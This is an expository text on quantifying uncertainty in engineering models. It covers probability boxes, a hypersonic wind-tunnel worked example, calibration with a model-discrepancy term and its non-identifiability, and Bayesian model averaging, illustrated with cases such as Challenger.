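Many statisticians are unconvinced by intervals. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. Cooke (2004), in *The anatomy of the squizzel*, sees "no viable alternative" to it for practical work, and bases this on an argument in which the statistician Leonard Savage defines belief through choices. Suppose John can choose one of two lottery tickets. One pays $10,000 if France wins the next World Cup and $100 if it does not, and the other pays the same amounts for the United States. If John chooses the French ticket, he believes in a French win at least as strongly as in an American one. Savage proved that if a person's choices follow certain rules of consistency, exactly one set of probabilities represents that person's beliefs. On this view, an engineer who decides to run a risky test is acting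 on a probability, even if nobody has written it down.

Cooke also doubts that analysts often meet a quantity about which they know only the bounds. Researchers at or working with the Delft University of Technology had carried out more than 10,000 elicitations of expert judgment, on subjects from crane accidents to volcanic eruptions, and had never had this problem, because the experts could easily state their uncertainty as a distribution. Cooke suspects that when analysts report otherwise, the analysts are reluctant to use distributions, rather than the experts. An interval can leave out some of what an expert knows. An expert who says that a radius lies between 0.13 and 0.14 m may think the middle more likely than the ends, and may not be certain that 0.129 m is impossible.

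Cooke is more concerned about dependence, which probability theory can express. He gives the example of about two million cars in the Netherlands, which each emit an average of 37 kg of nitrogen oxides a year, with a standard deviation of 50 kg. If the cars' uncertainties are independent, they largely cancel out, and the 90% range for the total is 74.9 to 75.1 million kg. If they are completely dependent, the range is 11.4 to 137.1 million kg. Neither assumption is realistic. In the actual study, the rank correlation was only 0.04 between two randomly chosen cars but 0.99 between two groups of 10,000 cars, because even a slight shared uncertainty dominates when enough cars are added together.

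Ferson had anticipated the objection that analysts usually know more about a quantity than its bounds. He agreed that they often do, but thought that nearly every real problem contains some ignorance that does not come from variability. Probability boxes can also use partial knowledge. *Constructing probability boxes and Dempster-Shafer structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) collected methods for building them from whatever data or theory is available. For example, if an engineer knows only that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, the probability that it is 0.5 or more could be anything from 0 to 1. If the engineer also knows that its average is 0.1, that probability is at most 0.2, since a larger one would push the average above 0.1.

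The Bayesian argument is strongest when somebody has to make a decision. Suppose a test is worth running only if the probability of damage is below 10%, and a probability box gives a range of 0 to 25%. Because the range extends to both sides of the limit, the engineer must either assume the worst, which may mean cancelling a safe test, or judge where in the range the truth is likely to lie, which brings back a degree of belief. In the satellite case, a Bayesian can reply that most close passes do end in a miss, and that a 0.5% chance of losing a satellite may be reason enough to move it. A low threshold for action helps, but no single threshold works for both good and bad data. NASA's analysts treat any probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold catches 91% of head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the satellites' combined size,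 65% when it is twenty times, and none above about 34 times.

In the exchange published as *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Ullrika Sahlin suggests, as a compromise, expressing ignorance as a subjective probability and turning it into a range of probabilities if the assessor has reservations about it. An engineer who has to show that a limit holds whatever the unknown value is still needs bounds.

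### A wind tunnel that must not get too cold

Roy and Oberkampf work through the whole procedure for a hypersonic wind tunnel, in which air travels at about eight times the speed of sound. The air starts almost at rest in a supply chamber, where its temperature (the stagnation temperature) is 1,200 K and its pressure (the stagnation pressure) is 20 megapascals (MPa), roughly 200 times atmospheric pressure. It then passes through a narrow throat into a widening nozzle, where it speeds up and cools. Below 80 K it can condense, which spoils the flow and can damage the object under test. The engineers therefore want to be 95% confident that the air is at 80 K or above where the test section begins. One run of the simulation gives a temperature of 85.3 K there.

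The stagnation temperature varies from one run of the tunnel to the next, which is aleatory uncertainty. Many measurements have shown that this variation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 K. The temperature in the test section is proportional to the stagnation temperature, so its standard deviation is about 2.8 K.

The epistemic uncertainty concerns the boundary layer, a layer of slow air along the walls that makes the tunnel effectively narrower. The effective radius of the test section is 0.14 m if the flow in this layer is smooth, or laminar, and 0.13 m if it is turbulent, because a turbulent layer is thicker. Nobody has measured which kind of flow occurs, and the change from laminar to turbulent could happen anywhere along the nozzle, so Roy and Oberkampf use the whole interval between the two radii. In a narrower tunnel the air expands less and stays warmer. By the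 standard formulas for this kind of flow, a radius of 0.13 m would give about 91 K. The coldest case is therefore the laminar one, which the single run assumed.

For the outer loop, they divided the interval into ten parts and took one radius from each, including both ends of the interval. For each radius, the inner loop drew 100 stagnation temperatures. The 1,000 runs produced ten curves, and the outermost curves formed the edges of the probability box. At the coldest edge, 80 K is nearly 1.9 standard deviations below the average, so the temperature has about a 3% chance of falling below 80 K. If the inputs were the only source of uncertainty, the tunnel would meet its requirement.

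Roy and Oberkampf next estimated the numerical error. They ran the same case on grids of 128, 256 and 512 cells and got 85.307, 85.824 and 85.954 K. The second change is about a quarter of the first, as expected from theory for their method, so they could extrapolate to 85.998 K for an infinitely fine grid. The temperature from the 128-cell grid, which they used for the sampling, is therefore about 0.69 K too low. They multiplied this difference by a safety factor of 1.25 to get 0.86 K.

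To estimate the model-form error, Roy and Oberkampf compared the simulation with made-up experimental measurements at lower pressures of 7, 10 and 12 MPa. They produced these by adding an assumed bias and some random error to the model's own output. The example can therefore illustrate the method, but it isn't evidence of how accurate such models are.

At 10 MPa, the ten invented measurements range from 78.5 to 86.4 K. Roy and Oberkampf plotted them as a cumulative curve with ten steps, next to the model's curve, and calculated the area between the two. This area, measured in kelvins, is the area validation metric. When one curve lies entirely to one side of the other, the area equals the difference between their averages. Here the measurements average 82.4 K, about 2.9 K below the model's average, and the area is 2.89 K. The area is 3.1 K at 7 MPa and 2.8 K at 12 MPa.

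The tunnel will run at 20 MPa, so they fitted a straight line through the three gaps:

gap = 3.518 − 0.0608 × pressure

At 20 MPa, the line gives 2.30 K. The 95% prediction interval, calculated with a standard statistical formula, extends 0.97 K on either side. Roy and Oberkampf used the upper end, 3.27 K.

| Source | Treatment | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Stagnation temperature | Bell curve, in the inner loop | Standard deviation of 40 K |
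| Effective radius | Interval, in the outer loop | 0.13 to 0.14 m |
| Model-form error | Margin on both sides of the box | 3.27 K |
| Numerical error | Margin on both sides of the box | 0.86 K |

Each margin goes on both sides of the box, even though the grid comparison suggests that the true solution is warmer than the computed one, and the invented measurements are colder than the model. The metric is an area, which has no sign, so it does not show the direction of the error.

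Roy and Oberkampf conclude from the widened box, with 95% confidence, that the probability of the temperature falling below 80 K is between 0 and 0.25. The upper figure may be too low. If the stagnation temperature follows a bell curve exactly, the model-form margin alone raises the probability at the coldest boundary to 0.24, and both margins together raise it to 0.34. Sampling error could explain part of the difference between 0.25 and 0.34, since each curve used only 100 samples. With either figure, the tunnel no longer meets the requirement.

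Roy and Oberkampf also write that there is "only a 75% likelihood" of staying warm enough, but the box supports a likelihood of at least 75%, and possibly close to 100%. They recommend a higher stagnation temperature. About 1,250 K would be enough with both margins included.

### The weak step

The grid error and the model-form error both come from extrapolating three results, but the grid extrapolation is better founded. Theory predicts how the grid error shrinks as the cells get smaller, and the three runs match that prediction. For the model-form error, Roy and Oberkampf used a straight line against pressure, which no theory predicts. They chose it for simplicity and say that other fits are possible.

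The line slopes downward, so the central estimate at 20 MPa is smaller than any of the gaps from the tests. The line reaches zero at about 58 MPa, which would mean the model has no error there. The slope may be due to chance. The ten measurements at 10 MPa scatter enough to leave an uncertainty of about 0.7 K in their average. If the other tests are similar, the 0.3 K difference between the largest and smallest gaps is weak evidence of a trend.

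The prediction interval widens with distance from the tests, so it adds 0.97 K even though the points lie within about 0.02 K of the line. It accounts only for error in placing the line, and is valid only if a straight line is the right shape. A curve through all three points would reach its lowest value near 15.5 MPa and climb back to 2.84 K at 20 MPa. Fitting that curve would use up all three points and leave none to estimate its error, so it would have no prediction interval. If the engineers instead assume that the gap does not depend on pressure, the same statistical method gives an upper value of about 3.70 K. The necessary stagnation temperature would then rise by only about 6 K, so the choice between a sloping line and a constant gap has little practical effect here.

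A change from laminar to turbulent flow could matter much more. Roy and Oberkampf set the test pressures low enough to be sure of a laminar boundary layer, but they do not know whether it will be laminar or turbulent at 20 MPa. The interval for the radius allows for the thicker layer that turbulence would produce. However, all three gaps come from laminar flow, so no formula based on them can reveal an error in the model that begins only with turbulence.

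Roy and Balch acknowledge that the method does not cover predictions where different physical phenomena occur, and suggest asking experts how much the uncertainty should change in those cases. They use the same method for the thrust of their nozzle, again with invented data and with tests only in laminar flow. Here the gaps grow with pressure, from 23.0 newtons at 1 MPa to 28.8 at 3 MPa, and the line gives 35.6 at 6 MPa. With the prediction interval, the margin is 45.3 newtons. The extrapolated error grows in this example and shrinks in the other because they invented different measurements for each.

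A small gap between prediction and measurement can be misleading even where tests exist. Oberkampf and Ferson (2007), in *Model Validation under Both Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, note that when the prediction is a probability box, the area metric can be zero because the measurements fall inside it. A zero means only that there is no evidence of disagreement, which is weaker than agreement, and a vaguer prediction is more likely to contain the measurements. Oberkampf and Ferson also call for better ways to extrapolate the metric.

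Roy and Oberkampf defend the extrapolation by comparing it with the common earlier practices of ignoring model-form error or calibrating the model to the tests. An explicit margin of 3.27 K improves on both because it changes the decision about the tunnel and shows where the uncertainty comes from. They also acknowledge that anyone predicting beyond the tests has to give up on assessing accuracy, and that some model-form uncertainty is hard even to identify, such as wrong assumptions about the surroundings in which a system will operate or the ways people may misuse it.

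More elaborate statistics do not remove the difficulty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) compares several methods of estimating uncertainty on a simple curve-fitting problem. Within the range of the training data, the methods' prediction intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should. When the test included points outside that range, every method became unreliable, because the predictions there depended mainly on the modelling assumptions.

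The margin for the wind tunnel also depends on a second model, a straight line for the error of the first, and nobody has tested that line at 20 MPa either. Roy and Balch's advice for their nozzle would help here too. They recommend measuring where the boundary layer becomes turbulent and running more experiments at or near the conditions of the prediction.

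## Why can data not separate wrong equations from wrong parameters?

The wind-tunnel engineers measured the model's error at three pressures and extrapolated it linearly to a fourth. If they instead tried to repair the model by adjusting its parameters and learning a correction to its equations at the same time, the measurements alone could not separate the two, because they show only the sum of the model's output and the correction. Many different pairs of output and correction give the same sum.

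### A machine with friction

O'Hagan (2014), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, demonstrates this with a machine that turns effort x into work y. The model is y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency without friction. Its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with effort:

reality(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At very low effort, the machine does almost exactly 0.65 units of work per unit of effort. At x = 4 it does 2.17 units, while the model with the true β gives 2.60. The discrepancy δ(4) is therefore −0.43.

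An engineer who does not know β could estimate it by fitting the line y = βx to noisy measurements and treating every deviation from the line as noise. O'Hagan did this for three ranges of effort. The table gives the estimates of β, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Observations | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
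| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

On the range from 0.1 to 4, the true value lies three standard deviations from the estimate after 11 observations and more than six after 91. With unlimited data the estimate settles at 0.565 with no remaining uncertainty. The table's entry of 0.656 is close to the truth by chance, since more data from the same range move the estimate away again.

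We can work out where the estimate settles. With unlimited data, the best-fitting line has the smallest average squared error, which gives

β = average of x · reality(x) ÷ average of x²

This is a weighted average of the machine's actual efficiency, reality(x)/x, with weights of x². The efficiency falls from 0.65 near zero to 0.54 at x = 4, and the average is 0.565 because higher efforts get more weight. Fitting the same machine over a different range of x would give a different estimate of its efficiency.

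### Convergence on the least bad value

Bayesian statistics does not prevent this. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible parameter value. Each observation multiplies a value's probability by how likely the observation was under that value. After rescaling, the result is the posterior. If one value predicts the data slightly better than another on average, its advantage compounds as observations accumulate, and eventually the value that predicts best has practically all the probability.

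The posterior converges on the candidate that predicts best, which is normally the true process if it is among the candidates. If every candidate is wrong, the posterior still converges on the least bad one. When the noise follows a bell curve, this is the candidate with the smallest average squared error. The posterior can never move to a process outside the family, because the prior gave such processes no probability. For the machine on the range from 0.1 to 4, a bell-shaped posterior makes the true β about a hundredth as plausible as the best-fitting value after 11 observations, and roughly a billionth as plausible after 91.

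In *Quantifying model prediction sensitivity to model-form uncertainty*, Portone, White and Hart (2025) fitted a straight line to 100 noisy observations generated between x = 0 and x = 2 from the curve 1 + x + 0.1(x² + x³). The posterior concentrated around a wrong intercept and a wrong slope, and the 95% prediction intervals did not contain the data. A least-squares fit gives an intercept of about 0.77 and a slope of about 1.56. Extended to x = 4, this line predicts about 7.0, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 on either side, while the curve's value is 13. The interval hardly widens because it reflects only the noise and the uncertainty about the two parameters.

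A parameter estimate close to the true value does not guarantee good predictions either. In O'Hagan's second example, an object in a hot medium heats up and then cools as the medium cools. The model has the right general shape but the wrong formula for cooling. With 91 observations from the first stage of heating, the estimated heating rate is 10.6, close to the true value of 10. However, the model predicts a peak temperature of 19.4, when the real peak is 12.2. With observations from a longer period that includes the peak, the predicted peak is 11.9, but the estimated heating rate is 12.8. Calibration adjusts the parameters to fit whichever part of the process the engineer measured.

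### Kennedy and O'Hagan's correction term

Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed estimating the parameters and the discrepancy δ(x) together, and illustrated the method with data from a release of radiation at Tomsk, Russia. Since nobody knows the formula for δ(x), they described it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. The modeller chooses the function's average, usually zero everywhere, its typical size, and how quickly the correlation between its values at two points falls with the distance between them.

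A case with two points shows how the correction works. Suppose that before taking any measurements, the modeller gives δ an average of zero and a standard deviation of s at both points, with a correlation of ρ between them. If an exact measurement then finds a discrepancy of d at the first point, the modeller's belief about the second point becomes

expected δ = ρd, with standard deviation s√(1 − ρ²)

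Close to the measurement, ρ is nearly 1 and the discrepancy is almost known. As ρ falls to nearly 0 farther away, the expected correction and its standard deviation return to their values before the measurement, zero and s.

O'Hagan added such a term to the simple machine and used data from efforts up to 4. The posterior for β became much broader and no longer got worse with more data, though it still missed 0.65. Predictions of the work done at x = 1.5, inside the range of the data, were good and improved with more data. More data did not improve the prediction at x = 6, which O'Hagan still considered acceptable, but predictions got worse at higher efforts.

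With the true β, the discrepancy is −0.43 at x = 4 and −0.90 at x = 6. If the correlation between these points is 0.5 and we measure only at x = 4, the formula for two points gives an expected correction of just −0.22 at x = 6. Farther from the measurement, the correction shrinks toward zero while the real error keeps growing. At x = 20, there may be almost no correction left. The real machine does 6.5 units of work at that effort, while the line with β = 0.565 gives 11.3.

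According to *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026), researchers still widely regard Kennedy and O'Hagan's method as the gold standard for predictions within the range of the data. The method has serious drawbacks when used to learn the parameters.

### Every parameter value can fit perfectly

Statisticians call a parameter non-identifiable if even unlimited data cannot determine it. The proof that this applies here takes two lines. For any parameter value θ, define

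δ_θ(x) = reality(x) − model(x, θ)

Then model(x, θ) + δ_θ(x) = reality(x) at every x, so every θ fits all possible data perfectly.

The table gives three such pairs for the simple machine.

| β | δ at x = 2 | δ at x = 4 | βx + δ at x = 4 | βx alone at x = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −0.12 | −0.43 | 2.17 | 13.0 |
| 0.565 | +0.05 | −0.09 | 2.17 | 11.3 |
| 0.50 | +0.18 | +0.17 | 2.17 | 10.0 |

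No measurement, however precise, can distinguish between these pairs. The last column shows what each predicts at x = 20 if the correction has fallen to zero by then. All three predictions are far above the real figure of 6.5, and the true β gives the worst one because the model without friction needs the largest correction with that value. Gardner, Rogers and colleagues (2021) similarly argue in *Learning model discrepancy* that true parameter values may help with extrapolation, but that an imperfect model is still very unlikely to predict well until its discrepancy is also worked out.

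The data cannot distinguish among the pairs, so the estimate depends on the prior. A Gaussian process prior centred on zero makes small corrections more probable, and a parameter value of 0.565 requires smaller corrections than 0.65 does. This helps to explain why O'Hagan's estimate missed the true value. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling* warns that the prior for δ can influence the parameter estimates however much data anyone collects. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018) recounts that statisticians had raised the problem in the discussion of Kennedy and O'Hagan's paper. According to *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019), the estimates are guaranteed to converge to the true physical values only if there is no discrepancy, or if the discrepancy averages zero over x and does not depend on the parameters. Friction meets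 neither condition, because it always reduces the work output.

### What knowledge of the error's shape adds

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan therefore used facts about friction to constrain the Gaussian process. They required δ to be zero at x = 0 because a machine does no work without effort, to have zero slope there because friction hardly matters at very low effort, and to be decreasing at x = 0.5 and x = 1.5 because friction takes away more work as the effort grows.

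The condition that δ has zero slope at the origin is enough to make β identifiable. The slope of reality is β plus the slope of δ, so at the origin it equals β, and enough data nearby would reveal it. The other conditions help when such data are scarce or noisy. At x = 0.5, for example, the real machine's work rises at a rate of 0.619 per unit of effort. If δ is decreasing there, β must be greater than 0.619, which rules out the estimate of 0.565.

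Extrapolation also requires knowledge of δ beyond the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging". Suppose an engineer knows exactly how the machine behaves up to an effort of x = 4. The engineer is also sure that extra effort never reduces the total work, and that each extra unit of effort adds no more work than the one before. The work at x = 6 must then lie between 2.17 and 3.07, and the true value is 3.00. At x = 20, the range is 2.17 to 9.39, which contains the true value of 6.5 but is much less useful. If the machine can jam at high effort, extra effort can reduce the work, and the lower limit no longer holds.

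Prior knowledge about the model discrepancy can come from theory that the modeller left out. The physicist Jordan Melendez notes that physicists often have some idea of what is missing from their models and can express it as a prior. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* of model discrepancy recommends asking experts for their judgement when there are few observations. But Gardner and colleagues point out that modellers choose a flexible Gaussian process because they know little or nothing about the discrepancy beforehand. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* adds that useful prior knowledge may be hard to obtain for a large program that the statistician can run but not inspect.

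### Other ways to settle the parameter

Some researchers redefine the parameter. The statisticians Tuo and Wu define it as the value that minimizes the average squared difference between the model and reality over a chosen range. Data can determine this value, but for the simple machine on the range from 0.1 to 4 it is 0.565, which is not the efficiency the machine would have without friction. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) distinguishes physical parameters, which have a meaning outside the model, from tuning parameters, which do not. Tuo and Wu's definition suits tuning parameters, since the aim there is only a good fit.

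Others estimate the parameters first and the discrepancy afterwards. *Process Optimization Under Uncertainty for Improving the Bond Quality of Polymer Filaments* (2026), a study of 3D printing, leaves δ out during calibration and then fits it to the remaining errors. This avoids confusing the two, but the parameters absorb as much of the model-form error as possible, as β does when it settles at 0.565. Gardner and colleagues use a more cautious first step, which keeps a set of parameter values whose predictions are close enough to the measurements, with an allowance for discrepancy. The engineer must choose this allowance without knowing the discrepancy. The second step also accepts parameter values from separate experiments, which avoids the problem if such experiments are possible.

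Measuring several outputs can help too, because one set of parameters then has to fit them all. *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* cites work by Arendt and colleagues in which this made the parameters easier to identify.

Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, make the parameters identifiable by fixing the average discrepancy in advance over certain regions of x, one for each parameter. They suggest setting it to zero if the modeller has no better information. The estimates can depend heavily on the regions chosen. For the simple machine with unlimited data, β comes out at 0.64 if we assume that the discrepancy averages zero between 0.1 and 0.5, and at 0.57 if we assume that it averages zero over the whole range from 0.1 to 4. An engineer who knows that friction is negligible at low effort will choose the first region, but nobody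 could tell from the measurements alone which region is right.

Li and Xiong tested their method on mirrors used in machines that print computer chips with extreme ultraviolet light. It predicted the mirrors' behavior accurately, and much better than existing methods, at temperatures far above those in the calibration data. The result shows that extrapolation can succeed when the recovered parameters are close to the physical ones and the equations remain adequate in the new conditions.

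### Moving the error inside the equations

All these methods add the correction to the model's output, so they correct only outputs that somebody has measured. Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues point out in *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) that the measured outputs seldom include the quantity of interest. For example, a δ fitted to a falling ball's drop times does not give the error in its speed on impact.

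Their solution uses the fact that many physical models combine a highly reliable theory with less reliable parts. For the ball, the reliable theory is Newton's second law and the less reliable part is the formula for drag. Oliver and colleagues put the error term into the less reliable part:

force of air = drag formula + error term

The program then solves Newton's law with this force. The error term changes the drop time and the impact speed together, so measured times provide information about unmeasured speeds.

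This can also turn an extrapolation of the whole model into something close to interpolation for the uncertain part. When the drop height increases from 60 to 100 m, the basketball's delay more than doubles. But the drag formula depends on speed, which only rises from about 20.4 metres per second after 60 m to 21.0 after 100 m. Timed drops from up to 60 m therefore test the formula at nearly every speed in the longer fall. Oliver and colleagues give the example of a building, where the law for the material depends on local stretching and temperature, not on the building's overall shape. The law can be used for a new building as long as the material's stretching and temperature stay within the tested range.

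They tried the approach on a simulated weight attached to a spring and a damper, a device that slows motion with a fluid. They wanted to predict the top speed of a weight of mass 5 from the positions of weights of mass 1 and 2 at several times. In the simulated reality, the fluid warmed up as it moved, which changed the damping, but the model assumed constant damping. They considered three engineers who know different things about the damping.

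The first engineer trusts the model and calibrates only the spring's stiffness and the strength of the damping. The estimates are very precise and the errors are small, but the calibrated model gives at most about a one-in-a-million chance of results as unlikely as some of those observed. Oliver and colleagues reject the model for extrapolation because it cannot explain its errors even on the data used to fit it.

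The second engineer knows that the damper model is wrong but not why, and lets the damping vary randomly by as much as needed to fit the data. The researchers conclude that this engineer cannot extrapolate with confidence either, because without a hypothesis about the cause, the engineer cannot predict how the error will change at a larger mass.

The third engineer uses the same equations and the same random damping, but has noticed that the damper gets warm. A heavier weight loses energy more slowly, so the fluid's temperature should vary less, and so should the damping. If that is right, the variation estimated from the lightest weight exceeds the variation for a heavier one. The data support this: when the engineer calibrates on mass 2 instead of mass 1, the standard deviation of the damping falls from 0.041 to 0.023. The prediction for mass 5 then gives the true top speed a reasonable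 probability.

The second and third engineers have the same formulas and data, but only the third has a reason to use the formulas at mass 5. The researchers tested the hypothesis on only two masses, in a simulation whose answer they knew, so the example illustrates the reasoning but does not show how often it works.

### What newer methods assume beyond the data

Researchers have since put error terms into many kinds of equations. Smyl describes terms that correct poorly understood chemical reactions in combustion models and terms that represent unknown sources or leaks in groundwater models. Portone and colleagues add a term c·x^a to the straight line they had fitted to a curve. They require c to be positive and a to be greater than 1, so the term can only bend the line upward, and they expect the curvature to be weak. The real curve is a sum of two powers, so this model is wrong too, and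 an ordinary Bayesian calibration could again converge on the least bad parameter values. To prevent that, they treat c and a as varying quantities and estimate how widely they vary. The posteriors for the intercept and slope then include the true values, and the 95% intervals cover the data.

Portone and colleagues then calculate how much of a prediction's variance comes from the error term and how much from the ordinary parameters. Before calibration, the error term had little influence except at the largest values of x, but afterwards it mattered at least as much as the slope and intercept at every x. The calculation needs no measurements, so engineers can use it early in a project to decide whether better equations or better parameter values would help more. But it counts only errors that the added term can represent. In their main application, the spread of a contaminant through uneven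 ground, they compare several forms of the missing term, all of them linear and acting the same way at every location.

Yadav and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Stochastic Subspaces via the Bootstrap Method for Characterizing Model Error*, estimate model error without writing down an error term. They run a large model under various conditions and save its states as snapshots. A standard method finds the few patterns that account for most of the differences among the snapshots, and solving the equations with only these patterns is much faster. Yadav and Zhang draw random samples of the snapshots, find new patterns for each sample, and solve the equations again. The spread of the answers represents the model's error, and they adjust the sample size until the spread matches the observed errors. Every pattern is a combination of snapshots, so the solutions automatically satisfy conditions such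 as a beam's fixed end.

In a simulated impact on a space structure, the method was tuned using only the velocity at one critical point. Its 95% intervals contained the velocity there 95.6% of the time, but the acceleration at the same point only 87.1% of the time. The full model served as the truth in this test, so the intervals had to account only for the error from using fewer patterns. In another test, the truth was a simulated structure whose stiffness differed from the model's, and the intervals contained the true value 95.0% of the time. But the snapshots came from 100 versions of the model whose stiffnesses had been altered in much the same way as the truth's, and engineers seldom know that much about how their model is wrong.

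| Method | What has to hold beyond the data |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process added to the output | The discrepancy returns to its assumed average, usually zero |
| Gaussian process with a restricted shape | The discrepancy keeps the shape that the modeller expects |
| Average discrepancy fixed on chosen regions | The chosen averages are right, and the equations stay adequate with the physical parameters |
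| Error term inside the equations | The trusted laws hold, and the uncertain part stays within its tested range or changes in a way the modeller understands |
| Random samples of snapshots | Real behaviour stays close to combinations of the snapshots |

Physical laws make the last three assumptions easier to defend than a return to zero, which has no physical basis, but some assumption is still needed. In 2025, Smyl still listed as a task for future research the development of methods that reliably widen the uncertainty outside the calibrated range.

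Any of these methods can fail because of a phenomenon that nobody has recognised. Oliver and colleagues note that if the phenomenon affects the quantity of interest but not the measured outputs, no step of their procedure will detect that anything is missing. They recommend many simple experiments on single parts of the model and a few on systems as complex as the real one. The simple experiments are cheap and good for calibration. Tests of the complete system are expensive and often harder to measure well, but they may reveal effects that nobody thought to model.

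## Can a set of rival models cover what each leaves out?

An analyst can use several models that rest on different assumptions instead of correcting one. If one model leaves out something important, another may include it, and the differences between their predictions give some idea of how much the choice of equations matters. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, argued that analysts should do this routinely. Analysts usually searched the data for the best model and then calculated as if it were known to be correct, ignoring their initial uncertainty about which model to use.

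### Averaging over models

Bayesian model averaging treats the choice of model as one more unknown:

p(y | data) = Σ p(y | M_k, data) × p(M_k | data)

Here y is the quantity of interest and M_k is the kth model on the list. Each model gives a probability distribution for y, weighted in the sum by the probability that the model is the true one. The analyst updates the weights with the data in the same way as the probabilities of parameter values. By the law of total variance, the variance of the averaged prediction includes the variance between the models' mean predictions, which an analyst who chooses a single model leaves out.

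Draper applied this to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints, and engineers worried that the O-rings would be less reliable in the cold. The forecast for the launch was 31°F, but none of the 23 earlier flights had launched below 53°F. An earlier analysis had fitted one curve to the records of those flights and gave a 90% interval of 0.5 to 1 for the probability that the primary O-ring in a joint would erode at 31°F.

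Draper used six models. Five of them fitted the earlier flights almost equally well, but at 31°F their average predictions ranged from 0.54 to 0.97. The sixth assumed temperature had no effect and predicted 0.05, but the data reduced its weight to 0.5%. Averaging the models gave an interval from 0.33 to 1. The launch still looked unacceptably dangerous, but the wider interval reflected how little one could learn about a cold launch from the warm flights.

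In Draper's other example, averaging helped less. In 1980, a working group at Stanford University forecast oil prices with ten economic models under 12 scenarios. Under the main scenario, the models' predictions for 1986 averaged $39 a barrel, with an implied 90% range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Draper later gave weights to all 12 scenarios and allowed for error within each model, which widened the range to between $20 and $92. Differences between scenarios, which the original range had left out, accounted for about 40% of the variance. Draper argued that investors who had seen the wider range would have hedged more. But even in the wider forecast, the probability of a price of $13 or less was below 1%, although one of the 12 scenarios had resembled what happened.

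### Is the truth on the list?

The statisticians Bernardo and Smith distinguished three situations, which Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, define as follows:

- *M-closed:* the true model is on the list, but nobody knows which one it is.
- *M-complete:* a true model exists but is not on the list. The analyst uses simpler models because they are easier to compute or explain.
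- *M-open:* the analyst knows that the true model is not on the list and cannot write it down, for lack of time, knowledge or computing power.

Averaging suits the M-closed case, where enough data will normally give the true model nearly all the weight. In the other two cases, the weight goes to whichever wrong model is closest to the truth, just as fitting a single wrong model gives the least bad parameter values. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), the readily available averaging software typically assumes the M-closed case.

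Analysts cannot include every possible model in the set. Draper considers ten yes-or-no observations. There are 1,024 possible sequences, and a model can give them any probabilities that sum to 1. That leaves 1,023 numbers to determine from ten observations, and each further observation roughly doubles that count. An analyst therefore has to give most conceivable models a probability of zero before seeing any data.

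### How two wrong models produce near-certainty

Statisticians often measure how well a model fits an observation by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that observation. The unit is the nat. A lead of one nat over a rival multiplies the odds in a model's favour by e, or about 2.72.

Suppose that measurements of some quantity follow a bell curve centred on 3.45, with a standard deviation of 1. The only two models being compared have the right shape and standard deviation, but one centres the curve on 3 and the other on 4. On average, the first model fits each measurement better by (0.55² − 0.45²)/2 = 0.05 nats. If the analyst starts with even odds and takes 200 measurements that average 3.45, this advantage adds up to 10 nats, and the odds in favour of the first model become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

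The same 200 measurements show that the first model is wrong. Their average has a standard error of 0.07, so it lies more than six standard errors from 3. Model averaging does not detect this because it compares the models only with each other.

Odds of 22,000 to 1 are also far too high for the claim that the first model is closer to the truth. The first model is closer if the true centre is below 3.5. An analyst who started with no preference among all possible centres would give that a probability of about 76%, or odds of only 3 to 1. Another 200 measurements would have an 8% chance of giving odds of at least 22,000 to 1 for the other model.

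*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) points out that when two models are equally bad, a small chance imbalance in the data can decide which one is favored. Suppose a coin is fair, but one model gives heads a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8. Each head multiplies the odds for the second model by four, and each tail divides them by four. Starting from even odds, if 100 flips produce 55 heads and 45 tails, which is ordinary for a fair coin, the odds for the second model become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one.

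In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) found the same behaviour in published research. Economists had compared nine versions of a widely used model of the economy, and one version received a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and repeated the comparison. In 35% of the samples some version received a probability above 0.99, but five different versions did so at least once. They showed mathematically, for a simpler type of model, that such swings are likely when the models differ greatly from one another. This is a problem for an analyst who wants a short list of models to cover a wide range of possibilities, because that analyst will choose models that differ greatly.

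Jewson (2026) says in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data will not generally fix the problem. One remedy the paper reviews is to give the data less weight by raising the probability each model gave them to a power below 1. With a power of 0.1, the lead of 10 nats would shrink to 1 nat, and the odds to 2.7 to 1. This prevents the false certainty, but both models are still wrong.

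### Expert weights and logic trees

Large earthquakes are too rare at most sites for the data to determine the weights, so seismic hazard analysts ask experts for them. The analysts arrange the rival models in a logic tree. Each fork is a question, such as how often earthquakes occur, and each branch is a possible answer with a weight. Each path through the tree is a complete model, weighted by the product of its branch weights.

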